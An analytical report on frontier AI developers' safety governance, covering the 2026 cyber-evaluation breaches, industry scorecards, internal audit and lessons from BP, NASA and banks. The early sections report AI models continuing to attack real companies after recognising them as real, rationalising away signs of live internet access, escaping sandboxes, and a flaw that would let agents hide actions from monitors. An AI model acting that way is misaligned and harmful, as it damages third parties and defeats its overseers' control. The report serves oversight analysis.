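OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July its staff began searching records of cyber evaluations for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day they had found three breaches, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 runs. The earliest breach dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for about three months before the search.

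Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests, ran the environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed the mistake. The mistake resembles the earlier example of a product team and a security team that each relied on the other, but here the teams worked for different companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could have missed it even with a perfect view of Anthropic.

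The three models behaved differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

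Anthropic at first described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave the models' behaviour more weight, listing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as problems alongside the poor security. The change matters for the choice of remedy, since a better sandbox does not change a model's willingness to keep attacking a company it knows is real.

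Nobody outside would have raised the alarm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Its own routine checks were also unlikely to find the breaches, because for most evaluations they consisted of automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the event. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained a breach. If the checks had covered a random tenth of all runs (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

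1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47,

and the reviewing system would still have had to recognise what it was looking at.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cyber tests. The incident involved neither Anthropic's staff nor Irregular's, and the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute is a government body with no product to sell, yet it had trouble with the same model, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for all of these cases.

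### How much the comparison can bear

Google's and Meta's incidents also involved Irregular. Three of the four developers therefore shared a supplier, so their failures are less independent than a count of four companies suggests. If a single misunderstanding or faulty configuration affected several of Irregular's customers, it would be a common-cause failure across companies. In that case, how each customer organised its safety staff would have made little difference unless someone on that staff inspected Irregular's machines.

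The lack of reported breaches at other developers is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found its breaches by searching old transcripts, so a developer that has reported none may not have searched.

OpenAI and Anthropic failed at different points. OpenAI ran its own environment, and its staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack without understanding what they meant. Anthropic used someone else's environment and noticed no signs of trouble until it looked for them. Better escalation would have helped OpenAI a great deal, but it would not have helped Anthropic, where staff had nothing to escalate.

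Anthropic had the more centralised process for deciding on risk and took longer to find its problem. This is only weak evidence against centralised decisions, because the process judges Risk Reports and releases, neither of which covers a contractor's network settings. At both companies, the test environment was largely outside the formal process, even though that process depends on evidence from the tests.

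People at both companies also dismissed correct warnings. OpenAI's on-call staff did so on 27 June. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes rejected the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer. Adding monitors alone does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because staff who receive more alarms have less time for each.

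### Pauses

Both companies first stopped work. OpenAI paused the research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each one separately before allowing it to restart. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning followed in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new secured environments first. This order is sensible because a pause that also stops safety research delays the work needed to end it.

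Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited a manual review or a better monitor.

OpenAI's first round of repairs was not enough. The model reached the internet in September through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the halt that followed, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

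The September escape shows that the new isolation still depended on people setting it up correctly, as Anthropic's tests had. OpenAI also reacted more strongly than it had in June, when its responders let the run continue even though they knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the research network. This time the company stopped its most important training in response to even limited access to the internet. Intense public attention may explain some of the difference.

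### Who gained authority, and what became safer

The lasting remedies are of two kinds, and some do a little of both.

| Remedy | Kind | State at the last report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one escalation procedure for misbehaving models | Centralises | Planned in August, without naming who decides |
| OpenAI: monitoring of training and tests in which capable models use tools | Adds a layer | Required since August |
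| OpenAI: separate network controls for each sandbox and for the surrounding cluster | Adds layers | Begun by August, with a further overhaul after the September escape |
| Anthropic: common rules for outside testers | Centralises the standard and adds layers | In use by 31 August |
| Anthropic: a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person | Adds a layer | In use by 31 August |
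| Both: embedded evaluators | Adds an outside check | Pledged in September |

OpenAI's escalation procedure is the clearest move towards centralised governance. The company promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond. It also promised to settle who can pause a run, isolate a system, arrange to notify outsiders or approve a restart. In August the procedure was still a list of decisions that didn't give the names or job titles of the people who would make them, so the on-call staff on 27 June could not have used it to find out whom to contact.

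The 30-minute rule on serious alerts is more concrete. Under this rule, the responders should have stopped the June run, because the alert was genuine and they knew what had caused it. But the rule applies only once a person or an automated system has rated an alert as one of the most severe. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered. By November it had Control Room for stopping jobs quickly, but the responders on 27 June had seen no reason to stop one.

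Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Its rules for outside testers now add several more. By default, a test should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also check that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor the run live. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, because a statement such as "you do not have internet access" can be false and could lead a model that believed it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

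These rules centralise the standard but leave testers to implement it. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules, and in July it had also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. The checks matter more than the commitments because both Irregular and Anthropic had believed that the original environment was sealed, so a signed commitment would presumably not have revealed the mistake.

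A written safety case, which Google prepares for models that reach its thresholds, might have exposed the error. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and a developer could also write one for a dangerous test. For Anthropic's tests, the safety case would have depended on the claim that the machines were offline, and its author would have had to produce evidence for that claim. Somebody would have had to examine the machines, because a safety case based on the contractor's assurance would have repeated the mistake.

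Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of a company-wide effort that began in early April and was not a response to the breaches. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. As advocates of a strong central unit want, the security team set one goal for the whole company, and it took priority over research where necessary. The effort still did not find the breaches, the earliest of which happened in the month it began. Anthropic said the work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

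Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could examine areas that its leaders have left out. By the end of October, METR had done substantial work with internal data from Anthropic and OpenAI, including its study of the pace of Anthropic's research. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood carried out a pilot review at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An internal team might overlook such a fault because it built the monitor, so the discovery is a good argument for letting outsiders in.

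The same review shows why access alone isn't enough. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they announced their findings on 22 October. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, as part of a broad review of its models' activity since July.

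## Scores and self-reports across developers

METR's staff have worked inside only a few companies, so outsiders who want to compare the whole industry have to rely mostly on what developers publish or agree to disclose in questionnaires. Two groups have turned this material into scores, and some companies have described their own arrangements in reports for the G7.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

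In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies that had published a safety framework, as they had promised at the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon, the chip designer NVIDIA, the start-ups Cohere and Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

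The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a hedged one, such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

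Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. They are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. For comparison, the researchers calculated that a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

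The gap between the median score and the score for the best provisions combined is widest for governance, at 20% against 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of this gap by adopting existing practices, since banks and airlines have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. For risk analysis, where the best provisions combined reach only 39%, good methods may not exist yet.

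That is plausible, but the 75% depends on the borrowed parts working together. The imaginary company would have G42's risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's risk officer, and would have to decide who prevails when they disagree. Some of the best provisions may also be promises that were easy to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capability, and a company whose models are less dangerous faces less pressure to act on an ambitious document.

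### No documented central risk function

Several of the governance criteria match the questions about written processes, central oversight and independence. These are the scores for the six companies whose arrangements are described above.

| Developer | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Central risk function | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
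| Anthropic | 75% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Most of these companies have written down how they decide on a release, but none documents a unit that coordinates all of its risk work. The other six do little better. NVIDIA scores highest, at 50%, for "teams tasked with risk management", but doesn't explain their exact roles. The plural "teams" suggests that even the highest-scoring company may distribute this work. Naver gets 25% for a working group, and Magic gets 10%.

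None of these developers is centralised in the sense that one unit sees everything. OpenAI and Anthropic seem centralised because the evidence on a release comes together in one place. OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group as a committee that advises management, and Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. But in the versions that the researchers scored, neither company makes anyone responsible for monitoring all the other places where risk can arise, such as test environments, contractors' traffic and research models in internal use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's worst known lapses of 2026 happened in those places.

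A zero means only that the framework doesn't describe such a unit, and the company may have one it hasn't disclosed. The researchers counted OpenAI's advisory group under a separate criterion, so a more generous scorer might give OpenAI some credit here too.

The overall scores are almost no help in telling a centralised developer from a distributed one. The central risk function is one of six equal criteria on advice and challenge. Those six make up 20% of the governance score, which in turn makes up 25% of the total:

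1/6 × 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 0.8%.

If Anthropic set up a perfect central risk function and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise from 34% to about 35%. Two companies could therefore have the same overall score but be organised in opposite ways.

Companies score little better on internal audit than on central coordination. Seven of the twelve score zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%. The researchers scored it no higher because they couldn't tell whether its auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedure. Outside audits are more common. G42 promises one every year, and Anthropic promised one roughly every year, but Anthropic's would cover only procedure, not the substance of its decisions.

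### Risks outside the list

Some of the lowest scores in the study are for efforts to find unknown risks before a release. Nine of the twelve companies get 0%, and the other three (Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA) get at most 10%. Most frameworks list two to four risks, often without explaining why they leave out others.

This weakens the case for the kind of central unit that developers would probably build now. A central unit working from such a list would coordinate work on known dangers very well but miss a new one. Distributed teams might notice the new danger sooner, but they would have no documented way to add it to the list.

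OpenAI did better in its original framework of December 2023, where it included a "dedicated workstream" for finding and adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The April 2025 version, published ten days before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, has no such workstream. The workstream probably wouldn't have stopped the update, because the framework was about catastrophes, but a company in the habit of looking for unlisted dangers might have looked for them elsewhere too.

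Meta is a partial exception. It scores 63% for finding new risks after a release, mainly because it holds threat-modelling workshops and says it could add new kinds of danger to its assessments. However, it would add them only at a late stage, once a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish.

### Do governance and safeguards go together?

In the study, developers with higher governance scores also tended to have higher scores for risk treatment. This suggests that developers do not commonly write a detailed formal process instead of building many safeguards, or build many safeguards and neglect the process.

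| Developer | Governance | Rank | Risk treatment | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 1 | 41% | 1 | 0 |
| G42 | 38% | 2 | 24% | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 3 | 38% | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 25% | 4 | 28% | 3 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 5 | 14% | 8 | 3 |
| Amazon | 21% | 6 | 23% | 6 | 0 |
| Naver | 18% | 7 | 8% | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| xAI | 16% | 8 | 5% | 12 | 4 |
| Meta | 15% | 9 | 20% | 7 | 2 |
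| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10 | 27% | 4 | 6 |
| Magic | 10% | 11 | 8% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Cohere | 7% | 12 | 12% | 9 | 3 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, square the differences in the last column and add them up, which gives 97.5. Then, for 12 companies,

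1 − (6 × 97.5) ÷ (12 × 143) ≈ 0.66.

Developers that score higher on formal governance also tend to score higher on safeguards. Google DeepMind is the largest exception, ranking fourth for safeguards but tenth for governance. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.80.

Google's low rank depends heavily on the wording of its framework. The previous version named three councils with a role in governance. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the researchers lowered Google's score for advice and challenge, although the councils may have carried on as before. If Google described its existing Launch Review forum in the framework, and the researchers gave the forum the 90% that G42 gets for its risk committee, Google's governance score would rise by 5.6 points, enough to overtake both Meta and xAI.

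One possible reason for the correlation is that companies that take risk seriously do both things well. Another is that some companies employ thorough writers, whose documents would score well on any criteria. In that case, governance scores should also correlate with the other two groups of criteria, but those correlations are much weaker, at 0.34 for identifying risks and 0.27 for analysing them.

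A third explanation is that companies can borrow both governance and security from ordinary corporate practice. Amazon fills nearly three pages of its framework with security measures and has the highest score for them, 74%, presumably because it has run a cloud business for years. An established company could therefore score fairly well on both governance and safeguards, even if neither improved the other. Google and Meta don't fit this explanation, because they are also large companies but have poor governance scores.

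Twelve companies are too few for a firm conclusion. If they were a random sample of developers, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Much of the correlation also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, which do well on both measures. Among the other ten companies it is only 0.44. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to distrust G42's second place, but leaving G42 out makes no difference to the result. Different people did the first scoring of governance and safeguards, which slightly reduces the risk that one person's general impression of a company raised or lowered both scores, but the same two reviewers then checked everything.

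The criteria for safeguards also don't directly cover common-cause failures, so a company could score well even if it had tuned all its safeguards on the same known attacks. No company shows that its safeguards are good enough to meet its own thresholds. The median score for measures against loss of control, the danger most relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, is 6%.

At least five of the twelve documents are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have replaced the versions that the researchers scored. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since then. OpenAI has not changed its Preparedness Framework, but it has added a second framework for regulators and reorganised the staff who apply the first.

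The study's most basic limitation is that it scores companies' promises. The criteria on culture carry a tenth of the weight but account for more than a third of xAI's governance score. xAI gets 75% for encouraging staff to speak up because it promised to protect employees who report breaches, but Devin Kim, a former engineer, says the company fired him for raising safety problems.

### Grades that include conduct

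The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does take Kim's kind of evidence into account. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using published documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the questionnaire. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began.

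Seven outside experts then gave the companies grades from A to F in six areas, covering 37 indicators in all. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Two of the six areas concern how companies organise safety.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
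|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Microsoft does not appear in the index. Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second among the five companies they have in common, but they rank the other three in opposite orders on governance. The SaferAI study has xAI slightly ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, in that order, while the institute's panel has Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, with xAI last.

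Part of the reason is that the two studies mean different things by governance. The index has only four governance indicators, one on a company's legal structure and mission and three on whistleblowing. A company could get a good grade without anyone knowing who can stop a release. The panel marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company, which Meta's framework doesn't mention. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both did very badly on how they investigate complaints.

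Who makes the decisions comes up under safety frameworks instead. The panel objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing this power. The institute also advises Google to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, because outsiders cannot tell which body could halt a deployment over senior executives' objections. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and xAI's defines no decision-maker or oversight body.

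These judgements agree closely with the SaferAI study, but they are not fully independent of it. The institute's own panel did the grading, but it used indicators and evidence from SaferAI for this area. If SaferAI overlooked an important document, both scorecards could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be.

The panel members also have their own views on the subject. Panelist Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, the advocacy group that later asked whether the model behind the Hugging Face attack had reached OpenAI's Critical level. Most people who know the subject well have taken a position on it, so this is no reason to dismiss her grades. But readers can't check how much any one expert affected the result.

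The index is more recent and covers Meta's April 2026 framework. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. However, the index's evidence ends just before the events that would have tested its grades. OpenAI's C in governance predates the merger of its safety teams with research and the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's B predates its disclosure about the contractor chats.

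OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use" of a model. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. It published this advice in the same month that OpenAI's research models attacked Hugging Face. However, that attack came from a test, and outside testing before internal use might not have prevented it.

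### Reports to the G7

Companies can also report voluntarily on how they manage risk under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme. Google's and Microsoft's reports include some of the details given earlier about their arrangements. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) analysed 20 such reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has read 24. Both analyses describe companies using layered risk management and internal governance bodies.

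The Future of Life Institute calls the OECD's work one of the first comparative views of how companies govern AI risk. Companies are hard to compare, though, because each chooses its own words and level of detail. In a tally of companies with a governance body, Google, whose Responsibility and Safety Council has unclear power over releases, would count the same as a company whose board committee could cancel a launch.

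"Layered" is as ambiguous in the companies' answers as it is elsewhere. Adding up the answers would show that many companies report layering, but not whether any company's layers are separate.

Some of the companies that report don't train frontier models, so a typical answer may not describe a typical frontier developer. Nobody has checked the answers. The index gives companies credit for submitting a report, which is reasonable as a sign of openness, but they get that credit whether or not the report is accurate.

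These reports are still useful for studying one company at a time. Google's report at least names a governance body, which its current framework does not. An outsider could compare a company's G7 report with its framework and later statements and ask about any contradictions, but it would take someone inside the company to find out which version was true.

### The missing auditor

That is normally a job for internal audit. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed experts, and 86% of the 51 who replied agreed that AI developers should have an internal audit team. This shows wide support among the kind of people who answer such a survey, but it is not evidence that auditors reduce risk.

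*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors might do. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to decide who will assess their risk processes and report the results to the board, but it lets them choose whether to employ internal auditors for this.

The auditors would first need to know what to examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels, which differ in cost and in how quickly the findings go out of date.

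- An audit of the model checks, for example, whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. It needs scarce specialists, may delay a release, and goes out of date as soon as attackers find new tricks.
- An audit of the surrounding systems checks whether access controls, logs, monitors and incident response work in daily use. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this.
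- An audit of governance checks who makes decisions, who can override them and how warnings reach the top. It costs the least and stays valid the longest.

Most of the outside testing that developers pay for covers models, but many of the known failures were in systems or governance. A systems auditor could have found that Anthropic's classifiers were not running on the contractor chats, or that test machines everyone believed were offline were connected to the internet. A governance auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave a recommendation on Astra, and told the board if it hadn't.

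Deciding when to audit is harder. The paper puts major model releases roughly 110 days apart, so a company that audited once a year would make about three releases between audits. Auditing everything before every release would take a lot of the safety staff's time. The paper therefore recommends different schedules for different subjects. For example, a company might review its governance once a year but check its monitoring continuously.

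They also favour a mixed team, with a permanent in-house chief audit executive and outside specialists brought in for particular tasks. Employees know the company and can see its secrets more safely, but their careers depend on it. Outsiders are more independent, but each one who gets access to model weights or unreleased research adds a security risk. To limit that risk, a company could give auditors different levels of access, have them work in a closed room from which they can't copy anything, or set their access to expire.

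No developer is known to have tried this design in full, and its proponents concede that independence would be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. An internal auditor reports to the board, so the design works only if directors are willing to act. OpenAI has a board committee that could receive such a report and the formal power to reverse a decision. At xAI, if an auditor had found that nobody was checking releases against the framework, there would have been no one to report it to with the power to overrule Musk.

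## What oil, spaceflight and banking found

AI developers have barely tried independent risk functions, but oil companies, NASA and banks have had strong, weak and largely nominal ones for decades. Official investigators have examined the failures in these industries far more closely than anyone has examined the AI incidents of 2026.

### BP's refineries and wells

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to SafetyNow's *Oil Safety Culture and Lessons from the BP Disaster*. BP let local managers make most safety decisions. In 2007, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, criticised BP for giving refinery managers wide discretion "without clearly defining process safety expectations, responsibilities, or accountabilities", as quoted in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* by Monteiro, Hopkins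 and Frutuoso e Melo. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks, rather than everyday injuries such as falls.

BP's central safety staff wrote standards for its sites but had no role in making sure the sites met them, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*. The refinery's process safety manager had no reporting line to the vice-president in charge of those staff, so the refinery had no official way to warn them.

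Five years later, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has analysed both accidents, blames a similar arrangement, in which BP's engineers reported to the line managers responsible for production and costs. If an engineer recommended an extra test that would take a day of expensive rig time, her manager could reject it before any senior engineer heard of it. A senior engineer might reject it too, but for technical reasons. BP's few central experts issued guidelines without checking how sites applied them, so standards varied around the world.

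Many companies try to combine central and local control by giving each site's safety manager two bosses, the head of the site and a head of safety at headquarters. Monteiro and colleagues argue that one of them usually has more influence, because typically only one chooses the safety manager, sets her goals and judges her performance, and she will care most about that boss's approval. If this is the head of the site, headquarters learns of a problem only when the site asks for advice. If it is the head of safety, the site still has a specialist who knows its equipment, but headquarters takes part in the important decisions. An AI company that puts a safety specialist inside a product team faces the same choice, and who decides on her promotion probably matters more than whom she formally reports to.

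A central unit can miss the main danger if everyone thinks someone else is responsible for it. Before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima nuclear plant, TEPCO held central risk meetings, but its list of risks never included a severe nuclear accident. The company explained that the department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety. After the accident, TEPCO set up an independent safety unit that reported directly to the board.

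These cases are less conclusive than they look, because investigators examine companies that have had disasters and rarely study decentralised companies that haven't. Monteiro and colleagues also did fieldwork at an oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017, but they chose it for its highly decentralised safety work and had no centralised company to compare it with. They accept that a decentralised company can operate safely, but they claim that among many business units, one will eventually make a careless decision under pressure.

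Suppose that a company has 20 units, each with a 2% chance of making such a decision in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

If a central office decided for all 20 units and was as likely to go wrong as a single unit, the company would have a bad year only one year in fifty. But a mistake could then affect all 20 units at once, so the average number of affected units would still be 0.4 a year. Centralising therefore reduces the average harm only if the central office makes better decisions than the units do. Hopkins argues that it will, because its staff are under less pressure to produce.

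The central safety function BP built after the blowout could in principle have tested this argument, but its effect on the risk of a major accident is hard to judge. Such accidents are so rare at any one company that BP might have gone years without another even if it had changed nothing. A fall in everyday injuries wouldn't prove that the risk had fallen either. In an interview published by IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, Hopkins said that general work on safety culture can reduce personal injuries, but that preventing a major accident requires strict adherence to the plant's safety case.

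### NASA and the purchase of safety

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, an official commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). Each of NASA's human space flight centres kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

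In 1990 government auditors warned that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA did not centralise the funding. After a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that programmes were still "buying" safety work from the centres. A programme with less money could buy less safety work, and the safety staff's jobs depended on the programmes they judged. One division chief represented his centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

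Nobody in the space shuttle programme's management was responsible for assessing the shuttle's total risk. From 2001 NASA required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards within each subsystem but not across the whole vehicle. NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

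During Columbia's launch, insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but the managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without them. Their analysis relied on a model designed for debris about 400 times smaller, and no safety official challenged it. The engineers' 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting.

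NASA had capable specialists and a central body with the power to act, but the two had little direct contact. Adding experts to the team would not have helped much if managers still heard only a three-minute summary of its findings.

The Board proposed to take decisions about technical rules away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. An independent technical authority would own the requirements, verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide on every waiver, so the programme could not waive a requirement without its agreement. In Flight Global, Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The executive summary, excerpted by Spaceflight Now, also called for an independent safety organisation with authority over all levels of safety oversight.

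The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is good evidence that the true rate is below about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. But the Navy also trains its crews constantly, records the reason for every technical requirement and keeps each director of the programme for at least eight years, so the record can't be attributed to independence alone.

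The Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force, was the Board's other main example. The Air Force's rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Board credits the independent checks with significantly reducing engineering errors, though differences in rockets and budgets may explain some of the gap.

NASA created some independent engineering capacity after the Columbia accident, according to BTW Media, and an outside task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the Board's 15 conditions for flying again. On the first flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, and NASA stopped flights again to redesign it. The shuttle made 22 flights between that launch and its retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. But even at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe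 flights would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

So the later record is compatible with a large improvement or with none.

The Board blamed NASA's culture as much as its structure. The National Academies note that inquiries into several disasters, including BP's and Columbia, often blamed a culture that gave safety too little priority compared with aims such as efficiency. If culture is the root cause, changing reporting lines may achieve little. Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* that structure creates culture. NASA's old habits returned after it reorganised following Challenger, which seems to count against his argument, but the reorganisation left out direct authority and independent funding, the changes that would have mattered most on his view. NASA's experience therefore shows that partial reform can fail, but not whether full reform would have worked.

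### What the banks' numbers show

Banks offer better data because there are many of them and their share prices show how badly each one did in a crisis. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some senior managers didn't realise how exposed their firms were to risky mortgages. They knew about the loans on their firms' books, but the firms were also exposed through separate investment vehicles, claims on other companies and complex securities. Each department could stay within its limits while the firm as a whole took a dangerous risk, which is a strong argument for a central risk function.

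Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether such functions work. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each company into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was.

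| Component of the index | Average in the sample |
|---|---|
| Has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
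| The risk committee meets more often than average | 43.9% |

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. That is about 12 days in a typical year, and the average fall was 4.7%.

In 2007 and 2008, companies whose index had been one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 10.6% lower tail risk. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. For an average company, that would reduce the loss on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Stronger risk management was associated with slightly smaller losses, which is useful but far from enough to make a company safe.

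Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk officers, in which case the officers would explain little of the difference in risk. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company's tail risk with its index from the year before, and looked at changes within the same company over time. This removes the effect of constant differences in culture, but a company that became more cautious could still have reduced its risks and strengthened its controls at the same time.

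Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used a second method, based on how other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. These changes predicted a company's own index in later years but, they argued, had no direct effect on its later risk. The main results held, and they concluded that changes in appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole effect. That is reasonable, though companies of similar size may also have changed their business in similar ways, especially after Congress loosened the limits on banks in 1999.

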